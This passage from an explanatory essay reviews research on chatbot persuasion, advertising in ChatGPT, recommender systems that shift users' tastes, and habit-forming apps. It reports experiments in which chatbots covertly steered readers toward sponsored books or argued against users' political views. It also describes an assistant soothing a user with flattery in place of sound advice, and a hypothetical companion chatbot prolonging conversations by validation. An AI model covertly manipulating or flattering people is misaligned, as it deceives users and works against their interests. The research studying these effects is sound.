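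Some people may have taken the dollar because the experiment annoyed them, which would explain why there was also a drop when the chatbot had only placed books first. But nearly four in ten people in the persuasion condition had chosen a book with no sponsor, and they had less reason to change their minds. The drop among people the chatbot had steered may therefore have been larger than 5 points.

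None of this shows whether the steered readers were worse off. They probably didn't lose much, because every book came from a list of the best books of a decade, and the chatbot looked for titles that matched their requests. A reader who took the sponsored book lost at most the difference between her favourite of the five and another decent choice. The same steering could cost insurance customers much more, since a customer may not discover that her policy excludes flooding until after her house floods.

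The conversations don't seem to have helped people find better books either. Participants who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The researchers couldn't have checked who enjoyed their book, because after collecting the data they found they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead.

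### Persuasion in ordinary use

The book experiment shows what can happen when someone asks for a recommendation and chooses straight away. Records of real conversations show much less about what people choose. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 cases, mostly about hotels and travel, in which someone asked an AI assistant for help with a possible purchase. Tannenbaum's company helps brands become more visible in AI answers. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 cases. The person sent another message about the same purchase in only 18, and nobody said they had bought anything or decided not to.

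The advice may still have had an effect. People who have found a hotel usually book it and have no reason to come back and tell the chatbot. Tannenbaum rightly treats the result as a limit on what conversation records can show.

Surveys have the opposite problem. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of American AI users said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The same share said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. These figures sound large, but they cover everything a person has ever asked. Suppose that each shopping conversation has a 4% chance of leading to a purchase. After 20 such conversations, the chance of at least one purchase is

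1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

A small effect in each conversation could therefore produce the survey's result.

The best evidence on persuasion in everyday use comes from politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

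Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. That is too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale detected a small effect. The single conversation of open persuasion moved support by 21 points.

The gap is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of these users never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen a topic they expected to come up often, and partway through they added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But even people who did see the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a full discussion.

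Concealed persuasion worked better in the book experiment than in the political one, probably because the readers had asked for a book. Few can have had firm opinions about the five titles, and they chose as soon as the conversation ended. The chatbot in the political experiment had to find a chance to raise its subject and then argue against a view the person already held. If shopping works the same way, an assistant should be good at steering someone who asks which running shoes to buy, and much worse at making her want running shoes while she is asking about her tax return. Galbraith worried more about the second kind of influence.

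Some requests fall between asking for a product and not thinking about buying anything. A man who tells his assistant that his weekends feel empty hasn't asked for a product, but the assistant could easily suggest a hobby that requires buying equipment, such as binoculars. Neither experiment tested requests like his.

Velez and colleagues also found some evidence that a chatbot can have a lasting effect on what people think of a product. In a side experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version improved people's opinions of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and about three-fifths of that effect remained three weeks later. This is better evidence of lasting change than the book experiment can provide, but the change is in opinion, and the researchers don't report whether anyone went on to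 use social media more.

A company that uses covert persuasion may also lose customers. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it about as much as everyone else during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers. They would appear first for Americans on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription (Fortune, 2026). The advertising business launched in February. By 21 October, it had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries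 at 83. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them see advertisements.

OpenAI reports its advertising revenue as an annual run rate, which is what it would earn in a year if recent sales continued. eMarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* reports that this rate grew from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it then rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales at the end of November. Actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be far below $3 billion, because the rate was much lower for most of the year and the latest figure follows a shopping peak.

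A language model selects the advertisements in ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system uses several turns of conversation to infer what a user wants, runs auctions among advertisers and places the winning advertisements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) adds that the system may also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. The company says that it always labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence the answers. Advertisers don't see private conversations.

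If a woman asks ChatGPT about her itchy scalp, she gets an answer and perhaps a labelled shampoo advertisement underneath it. A chatbot that behaved as in the persuasion condition of the book experiment would recommend the sponsored shampoo in the answer itself and find fault with the others. The 61.2% figure therefore shows how much influence a company could have if it used the answers to sell, not how well ChatGPT's advertising works. The condition closest to ChatGPT's advertising is placement, where the figure was 26.8%, but even there the chatbot included the sponsored book among its own recommendations, without a label.

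There is little public evidence on how well ChatGPT's advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining in August that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI cites an online shop that got a threefold return on its advertising. Such returns normally count sales, not profit. If the shop kept 30% of each sale, the margin that Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman assumed for television advertisers, it earned back 90 cents for every dollar it spent. Some of those customers might have bought without seeing the advertisements.

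The claim that advertising doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers comes from OpenAI itself. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) noted widespread speculation among users who believed they had seen paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. A user can't tell from her own conversations whether a placement was paid for, since a brand might appear because it is popular. Outsiders could do better by asking the same questions thousands of times and checking whether a brand turns up more often once it starts to advertise. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that covert political persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can look for it.

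### What might change the design

OpenAI has reasons to keep advertisements out of its answers. People use ChatGPT partly because they trust it, many pay for it, and they could switch to a rival if they thought its advice was for sale. In all three experiments, participants disliked or devalued what they got when they noticed or learned about the persuasion, which gives some support to this worry.

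But companies also have a financial incentive to steer people. According to Axios (2026), most campaigns on ChatGPT use cost-per-click bidding or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales, so OpenAI earns more when its advertisements get people to act. In the book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored product more than doubled when researchers told the chatbot to persuade them. A company that keeps its answers neutral gives up that kind of increase. The advertising agency WPP Media expects generative AI advertising to be worth $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030. The loss of trust also depends on people finding out, and about 85% of participants reported no bias when the models concealed what they were doing. A company with a billion users would find this harder to hide than researchers did for 11 minutes, because employees, journalists and auditors might expose it.

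Company policy can also change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling". OpenAI now plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. That could mean letting a customer ask a shoe company about sizes in a chat where she would know she was talking to a seller. It could also mean sponsored text within ordinary answers, which Tang and Shin describe as "just a step away".

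If companies took that step, labels would probably not protect people very well. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives, having independent auditors check the instructions companies give their models, or restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. Separating the two looks most promising, because the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first had little effect on what people chose.

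Even with complete separation from advertisers, the provider would still have an interest in people buying something, as Galbraith's rival detergent makers do. If a man says that his knees hurt when he runs, OpenAI can probably sell an advertisement under an answer about shoes, but perhaps not under one that tells him to rest for two weeks. The assistant didn't advise anyone to drop or postpone a purchase in any of Tannenbaum's 67 cases, but those people had asked for help with buying, and the conversations all date from before ChatGPT had advertising. Checking whether answers favour particular advertisers wouldn't reveal a bias towards buying in general.

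## Why an optimising system may change its users' tastes

In the book experiment, the chatbots promoted certain books because the researchers had told them to. But a system can also change what people want without being told to, because people would use it more if their tastes were different.

### A two-period example

Suppose a video service can show a woman either documentaries or short clips. She prefers documentaries now, but a week of clips would give her a lasting taste for them. With invented numbers, these are the hours she would watch in a week:

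| | Documentaries | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original taste | 2 | 1 |
| New taste, after a week of clips | 1 | 4 |

Over two weeks, documentaries get 2 + 2 = 4 hours. Clips get only 1 hour in the first week, but then her taste changes and they get 4 in the second, for a total of 5. A system that maximises total hours will therefore show her clips. A system that maximises only the coming week's hours will show her documentaries, because they get 2 hours and clips get 1. Her taste stays the same, so it will show her documentaries again the next week.

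The system can prefer clips even if it looks only one week ahead. If it values an hour next week at a fraction *δ* of an hour this week, it prefers clips when 1 + 4*δ* > 2 + 2*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* > 1/2.

A system can change its users' tastes without anyone at the company intending it. Developers sometimes train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and favours those that led to a higher score. If the system shows clips to some viewers and their two-week viewing totals rise, it will show clips to more people. It can do this without any concept of taste, and its developers may see only that viewing has gone up.

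*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict and limit how a recommender system (software that chooses what to show each user) would change its users' tastes, before a company releases it. Several researchers had already pointed out the incentive for such systems to cause these changes. The paper notes that some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content matches them or because the people who hold them are keener.

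Carroll and colleagues tested this idea on simulated users who were easier to engage when they had certain tastes, because those tastes made their choices more predictable. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. But the long-term system scored −0.08 when judged by the users' original tastes, compared with 1.99 for the one-step system. When the researchers also rewarded the long-term system for choices that suited users' original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, its engagement score fell to 5.28 and its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21.

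These results show that the incentive can affect what a system learns to do. They aren't evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase the system's reward.

### Systems that assume fixed tastes

Limiting a system to looking one step ahead is only a partial solution. In the simulation, the one-step system still moved people's tastes, though by less. If clips had earned 3 hours in the first week, a one-step system would have chosen them too, and changed the woman's taste as a side effect.

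It can even help if a system looks further ahead. A misleading headline may get a click today but make the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and a one-step system ignores that loss of trust. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), avoiding this kind of clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems with longer horizons.

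Many recommender systems don't account for changing tastes at all. They treat each user's taste as a fixed quantity to estimate. To see what happens when that assumption is wrong, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, modelled users who drift towards whatever the system recommends:

*new taste = old taste + β × (recommended item − old taste)*

Suppose 0 stands for a pure taste for documentaries and 1 for a pure taste for clips. If a user's taste is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, one recommended clip moves it to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. In the model, *β* shrinks over time, because tastes tend to settle.

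The system estimates a user's taste from their reactions and mostly recommends what it predicts they will like, but sometimes tries other things. If it does this often, users all end up with the same taste wherever they started. If it mostly sticks to its predictions, they can end up with different tastes depending on where they started, and each comes to prefer what the system keeps recommending. In one simulation, a setting controlled how closely the system stuck to its predictions, and raising it from 7 to 8 was enough to switch the outcome from one shared taste to different tastes.

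In the single-user model, the system's estimate eventually matches the user's taste, even though the system wrongly assumes that the taste never changed. A company that checked the predictions would find them accurate, partly because the user's taste had changed to fit the recommendations. Accurate predictions therefore aren't evidence that a system has left its users' tastes unchanged.

Users can also affect each other through the system. When the system has little data about someone who rarely visits, it may treat her like a similar person who visits often. In Lankireddy and colleagues' simulations, the two can end up with the same taste. Here other people's tastes reach her only through the producer's software, whereas Hayek expected the example of other people to protect consumers from a single producer.

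All of this depends on people coming to like what they see more of. Someone who got sick of clips after a week would come to like them less, and we can't tell from the model how many people are like that.

### Choosing a better objective

If maximising hours gives a system an incentive to change tastes, perhaps developers should have it maximise something else. Carroll and colleagues looked for a better objective in their 2024 paper. They treat a person's taste as part of the situation that the system's actions can change. The same events may score differently under different tastes, so a designer has to decide which taste to use. They compare eight answers, which are easier to follow when applied to the woman and her videos. We assume that the hours in the table measure how much she values each kind of video, and that her taste would have stayed the same without the system.

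| What the system maximises | What it shows her | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Value by her taste at each moment | Clips (5 against 4) | Rewards changing her taste |
| Value by her final taste | Clips (8 against 4) | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Value by her first taste | Documentaries (4 against 2) | Can hold her to a taste she would have outgrown |
| Value by the tastes she would have had without the system | Documentaries | Can't help her improve on those tastes |
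| Value at each moment, with no effect on her taste allowed | Documentaries | Rules out teaching her to like anything |
| Value one step ahead | Documentaries | Can still choose clickbait |
| Value by a taste the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to pick the taste |
| Only what every taste ranks at least as high as doing nothing | Documentaries, if doing nothing leaves her with them | Often allows only doing nothing |

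A recommender system trained to increase long-term engagement pursues roughly the first objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two tastes and a permanent change between them, such a system will always change the taste if the new one produces more engagement on average and the system optimises over a long enough period. Here the new taste adds 2 hours of viewing a week, so even if changing it reduced viewing by 100 hours, the system would recover them within 50 weeks.

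The second objective matters for chatbots because training them on people's ratings rewards whatever leaves the user satisfied at the end, which can be flattery as well as good advice. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by getting her to eat vegetables, and she ends up happy with it.

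Scoring everything by a person's first taste can still give a system an incentive to change that taste. Suppose Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, which changes what he wants and makes him miserable.

Five of the eight objectives choose documentaries, and most people would probably call that the right answer. But suppose we replace the clips with subtitled Korean films, which the woman finds hard work in the first week and loves from then on. The numbers are the same, so the same five objectives still choose documentaries, and she misses films she would have been glad to discover. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to tell which influence is good from the mathematical structure of a case.

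The last objective in the table, which is their own, uses the same idea as Bernheim and Rangel's welfare rule, accepting a change only if it is better according to every taste. This restricts a shift towards Korean films as much as a shift towards clips. They remain fairly optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose tastes are changing without a theory of how to do it. People do manage this, but a friend usually has no financial interest in how much television somebody watches, whereas a streaming service may.

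### A limit on influence

Instead of looking for the perfect objective, designers could let a system pursue an imperfect one and limit how far it moves people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit of this kind, which they call bounded influence. They compare the taste a person would be expected to have under the system with the taste she would be expected to have under some baseline:

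*Δₜ = distance between her expected taste at time t under the system and under the baseline*

The system must then satisfy two conditions:

*Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B* and *Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every t*

Here *B* is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and *δ_max* is a limit for each step.

Suppose we measure a woman's taste for clips by how often she would pick them from a neutral menu. Under the baseline, she would pick them 10% of the time. Under the system, she would pick them 15% of the time after one month, 25% after two and 40% after three. The distances from the baseline are 5, 15 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 50. If the budget for the total is 60 points and the limit for any one month is 20, the system stays within its budget but exceeds the limit in the third month.

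Kanwal and Tran want the second condition to control how fast tastes change, but as written it limits only their distance from the baseline. A system could move her tastes the full 20 points in the first month. To limit the speed, the rule would have to cap how much that distance can grow each month.

The budget also penalises small, permanent changes, including those that come from discovering something she really likes. A shift of 20 points that disappears after three months uses up 60 points, and so does a shift of 5 points that lasts a year. If the smaller shift lasts any longer, it breaks the rule. A designer could avoid this by counting only new movement against the budget, but then a bad change would use up no more of the budget however long it lasted.

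### Who sets the baseline

The rule also depends heavily on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that it might sometimes be minimal intervention, but that in education it could be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing tastes involve something like addiction. Under that baseline, a system that helped a smoker lose his craving would use up its budget.

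In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a baseline to stand in for having no recommender. An advantage of this baseline is that a company could test it on some of its users. But random recommendations aren't neutral either. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, they pull everyone's tastes towards the average of the catalogue, so a company that filled its catalogue with clips would move the baseline towards clips too.

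If companies chose their own baselines, each could use the current version of its product. An update that moved people's tastes by 10 points would be within a 20-point limit, and the updated product would then become the baseline for the next update. After five updates, tastes could be 50 points from where they started, even though no update broke the rule. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline, but would then have to decide which tastes people ought to have had.

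Users could set their own limits instead. The woman might tell the service that she doesn't mind being introduced to new films but doesn't want to watch more than she does now. This seems the best option when people know in advance what they want, and it leaves the judgment to the consumer. It works less well if the service can also influence what she says she wants, and few people would know what limits to set on tastes they haven't yet acquired.

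### Evidence from real platforms

When a real platform changes its recommendations and people start watching more, it is hard to know whether their tastes have changed or the system has got better at serving the tastes they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies an experiment on a large short-video platform where this problem is especially clear. For a week, between 1 and 5 in the morning, the platform promoted certain videos to a randomly chosen group of users. In these videos, celebrities told people to go to sleep. Late-night use in this group went up by 14.75%. Eight weeks after the campaign it was still 3.6% higher, even though the campaign had affected only about one in 400 of the videos the platform recommended to the group each day.

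Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and corrected its estimate after seeing how those users reacted to the reminders. Afterwards, it recommended more videos from related categories, such as games and sport. People also became more likely to watch what it recommended. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, we would expect this increase to be concentrated in the categories related to celebrities, but it wasn't. Viewing of live streams, which a different system handles, didn't change. The researchers can't fully rule out that the videos changed the users too. Still, the experiment is better evidence that a system can learn to do the opposite of what its owners intended than that it can change tastes.

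People can also learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure what she likes and finds out by trying what a provider chooses to offer her. If a service only shows her comedies with famous actors, she may not discover whether she likes the comedy or the actors. Her choices can then look inconsistent or seem to shift, although her underlying taste hasn't changed. The provider still has a lot of power, because what it offers can stop her from learning.

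Large experiments on choice don't settle whether recommendations change tastes either. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of programme more often and others less, with about a million users in each group. This is a good way to measure how recommendations affect what people watch during those weeks, but as with the book experiment, only later choices, made without the altered recommendations, could show a change of taste.

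The strongest recent evidence of lasting change comes from politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their opinions on current political issues more conservative, but didn't change which party they identified with. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm after it was switched off.

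This is good evidence that a deployed system can change what people think, and that the change can outlast the system. It doesn't show that the algorithm promoted conservative views because people who adopt them use X more, as the clips example would suggest. Engagement and opinions both changed, but one needn't have caused the other. Policy opinions may also work differently from tastes in films or shoes, which people can test by watching or wearing them.

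A video service could test this more directly by giving two random groups different recommendations for several months, then offering both the same unpersonalised menu and recording what they chose. If the groups still chose differently weeks later, the recommendations would have had a lasting effect on what people wanted. The service would need to ensure both groups had tried the same kinds of programme beforehand, since otherwise one group might have discovered something the other had never seen.

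## Habit, addiction and products built for engagement

A video service can also get people to watch more without changing what they like, by making it hard to stop. Suppose three people each watch for an hour every evening, so the service records the same viewing time for all of them. The first enjoys the videos and would choose the same hour if she planned her week in advance. The second watches partly because he watched yesterday, and would watch less after two weeks away from his phone. He has a habit, though he may be happy with it. The third plans each morning to watch for only ten minutes. She is dependent, in the sense that her habit keeps her from following her own plans.

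### Rational addiction

Addiction looks like the clearest exception to the idea that people choose what is good for them. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually involve planning ahead. In their model, past use builds up a stock, *S*, which fades over time. If *c* is current use and *δ* is the share of the stock that fades each day, then

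*daily change in S = c − δS*

If someone watches for 60 minutes a day and a tenth of her stock of past viewing fades daily, the stock settles at 600 minutes, where she loses as much each day as she adds. With a harmful habit, a larger stock makes her worse off but also makes another hour of watching more attractive. A forward-looking person takes both effects into account when she compares the pleasure of watching now with its full price, which is whatever she pays plus the value of the harm it will do her later. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads her to use more later, even after she has allowed for that price. By this definition people can also be addicted to jogging or religion, where a larger stock makes them better off.

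The theory predicts that people will cut back before an expected price rise, because they have less reason to build up a craving that will soon be expensive. A permanent price rise should reduce use modestly at first and more as the stock runs down. When strong addictions end, they should end abruptly, since someone who is about to use very little has little to gain from using a lot today. There can also be a threshold below which use dwindles to nothing and above which it keeps growing. A stressful year can push someone over that threshold and leave her addicted after the stress has gone.

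Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that many people become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if somebody stopped them. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and thought both would act once they found a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

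If this is right, the only extra reason a government has to discourage an addictive product is to prevent harm to other people, because the user has already counted the harm to herself. A company that makes its app more habit-forming isn't taking advantage of her either, because she foresees the habit and uses the app only if it is worth it. But this conclusion holds only if she sticks to her plans as well as looking ahead.

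### Overweighting the present

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that people do look ahead. When American states had passed a cigarette tax but not yet introduced it, smoking fell before the price went up. But a woman can foresee tonight's temptation and still give in to it. Gruber and Köszegi therefore kept the stock of past use and changed how people weigh time, giving everything after the present an extra weight, *β*, of less than 1. Leaving out ordinary discounting,

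*value now = benefit now + β × (later benefits − later costs)*

Suppose an evening on an app gives a woman a benefit of 5 that night and causes her a harm of 8 the next day, because she will be tired at work. The net effect is −3. If *β* is 0.5, then in the morning she gives both the benefit and the harm half weight, because both lie ahead. The evening is worth 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 to her, so she plans to leave the app alone. By the evening, the benefit is immediate and gets full weight, while the harm still gets half. The app is now worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her, so she opens it, even though she has learned nothing since the morning that would explain the change.

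The 4 that she ignores in the evening is an internality, a harm that her choice does to her future self. A charge of 4 corrects the choice, because the evening is then worth 5 − 4 − 4 = −3 to her when she decides. Any charge above 1 would have kept her off the app that night, but a charge of 4 also leads her to the right choice on other nights. If a friend's wedding video made the app worth 9, she would still open it, and rightly. If it was worth 6, she wouldn't, whereas with a charge of only 1.5 she would wrongly open it. The government can give the money back to users as a group, so the charge needn't make them poorer.

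Gruber and Köszegi find that the best charge is somewhat lower than this for people who know their own weakness, because they already smoke less today to make it easier to resist tomorrow. It is higher for people who don't know their weakness. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that even a mild bias, a *β* of 0.9 from one month to the next, creates an internality large enough to justify a tax of at least a dollar on a pack of cigarettes.

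It isn't obvious why the government should favor what the woman wants in the morning over what she wants in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel's rule wouldn't settle this, because she chooses differently at the two times. Gruber and Köszegi use her long-run preferences because she would vote according to them if the tax started tomorrow. They also have a partial answer that doesn't require choosing between her preferences. In their model, a small tax benefits her by the standards she holds at every moment, since she loses almost nothing by using slightly less today and gains from using less later. This argument is less convincing for someone with little time left to live, and it doesn't justify a large tax.

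A charge may also lead companies to change the product. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* considers producers who respond to a tax by making nicotine easier to absorb, and argues that such taxes can still help but may work less well. A company charged for every hour people spent on its app could likewise adjust its recommendations until users were willing to put up with the charge.

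### How much use people would rather avoid

The two theories differ on whether people would want a lock that only makes it harder for them to give in. A rational addict has no use for one because she never expects to break her plans, but someone who knows that she overweights the present might pay for one.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for habit formation in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it stayed lower than the other participants' use, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes in the next three, which is good evidence of habit.

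Separately, a random group got a tool for setting daily time limits, most of which they couldn't immediately override. Although they weren't paid to use it, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and on average they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This willingness to restrict themselves is hard to reconcile with rational addiction.

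The researchers also used the payments to test whether people look ahead. Participants learned about the payments three weeks before they began, and a forward-looking person would have started cutting back at once to weaken the habit in advance. Participants cut back only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for such a person, and possibly not at all. Yet they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They seem to have known that the apps are habit-forming but largely ignored this when using them.

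Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The time limits reduced use by only 22 minutes a day. The rest of the estimate comes from their model, in which each day's overuse strengthens the habit and increases later use. The 31% is therefore less certain than the experimental results, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

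If the estimate is about right, people would have chosen more than two-thirds of their use in advance. The average also hides large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A charge on every hour of use would fall on both groups. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off for having it.

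The figures may be out of date, because short videos have become much more popular since 2020. The participants were also adult volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits. Most people never use the limits already on their phones. Those from Apple and Google are easy to override. Gruber and Köszegi doubted that markets would supply anything much stricter, because whenever one firm sells self-control, another can profit by helping people escape it. A short delay might be a good compromise. Some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, by which time the temptation may have passed.

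### Wanting everyone to leave

People can also wish a product didn't exist even when they have no trouble controlling their use of it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their method rewarded honest answers, because a student's answer could determine whether she had to deactivate her account and what she received for it.

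On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the platform while everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. If the other participants at their university were leaving too, these amounts fell to $39 and $37. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

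These answers are consistent if being the only one without TikTok is worse than either using it or living on a campus without it. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a user, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. If she would also need $55 to quit while everyone else stays, being left out is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She stays because −$24 is better than −$79, but an economist who looks only at her choice concludes that TikTok is worth $55 to her. The most common reason users gave Bursztyn and colleagues for staying was fear of missing out.

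When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, students placed a large positive value on keeping them, which suggests that the earlier results don't simply reflect dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits. Low participation is a more serious limitation, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants also thought the mass deactivation would probably not go ahead, although those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less.

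Rational addiction offers no defence here, because each user harms other people by making staying away worse for them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, much like the shampoo campaign that made people embarrassed about their hair. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount people would pay to be rid of it rose to $43.

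The two experiments suggest how to distinguish several reasons for spending an hour a day on an app:

| Main reason | Would she use it less after a break? | Would she limit her own future use? | Would she rather nobody had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | No | No | No |
| Habit | Yes | No | No |
| Dependence | Yes | Yes, if she knows she has a problem | Perhaps |
| Fear of missing out | No | No | Yes |

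### Why engagement misleads

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan show how a company could misread its users even if it wanted only to please them. They model a user as having a deliberate side, which decides whether to open an app, and an impulsive side, which can keep her there. The company takes how long she stays as a measure of how much she values what it shows her.

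Suppose a woman opens an app to see a friend's video, which is worth 10 to her. Clips follow, and each is worth 1 less to her than whatever else she would have done with the time. If she has a one in five chance of stopping after each clip, she watches five on average and gains 10 − 5 = 5. The company then makes the clips play automatically. Her chance of stopping falls to one in ten, so she watches ten on average and gains nothing. Viewing has doubled, so the change looks like a success. If her chance of stopping falls to one in twenty, she watches twenty on average and loses 10. On reflection she may delete the app, but until then the company's figures keep improving. Viewing would also have risen if the company had found clips she liked better, so the company can't tell from total viewing whether she is better or worse off.

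She could try to teach the system what she wants by turning down what tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working, but a favourite singer's songs are distracting and keep him listening longer. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 5 to him and one of the singer's songs is worth 4. If he turns down the singer, he loses 4 now and gains 1 on every later recommendation. If he values each recommendation at a fraction *γ* of the one before, refusing is worthwhile when

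*5γ / (1 − γ) > 4 / (1 − γ)*, or *γ > 4/5*

Shirali measures foresight by 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account. Here it has to be more than five. In general, it has to exceed the value of the better option divided by the difference in value between the two options. If calm music were worth only 4.1, he would have to look more than 41 recommendations ahead, though he would also have less to gain.

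This applies when so many other users prefer the singer that the system would otherwise treat the listener as one of them. The people who most need to retrain a system will therefore rarely find it worth the effort, because they give too little weight to the future. A button that signals disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers the listener's utility by 0.5 and the singer keeps him listening twice as long as calm music does, the foresight he needs falls from 5 to 3.5. But the model assumes that he knows how much he values each kind of music and that the system can work out his strategy.

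### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as friends or partners, could create similar problems. Shirali gives the hypothetical example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. A company would have an incentive to build such a chatbot if it earned more from longer conversations. With a flat subscription, longer conversations bring in no extra revenue and use more computing power. But the company still wants the user to renew, and she might do so because the chatbot helps her or because she can't face giving it up.

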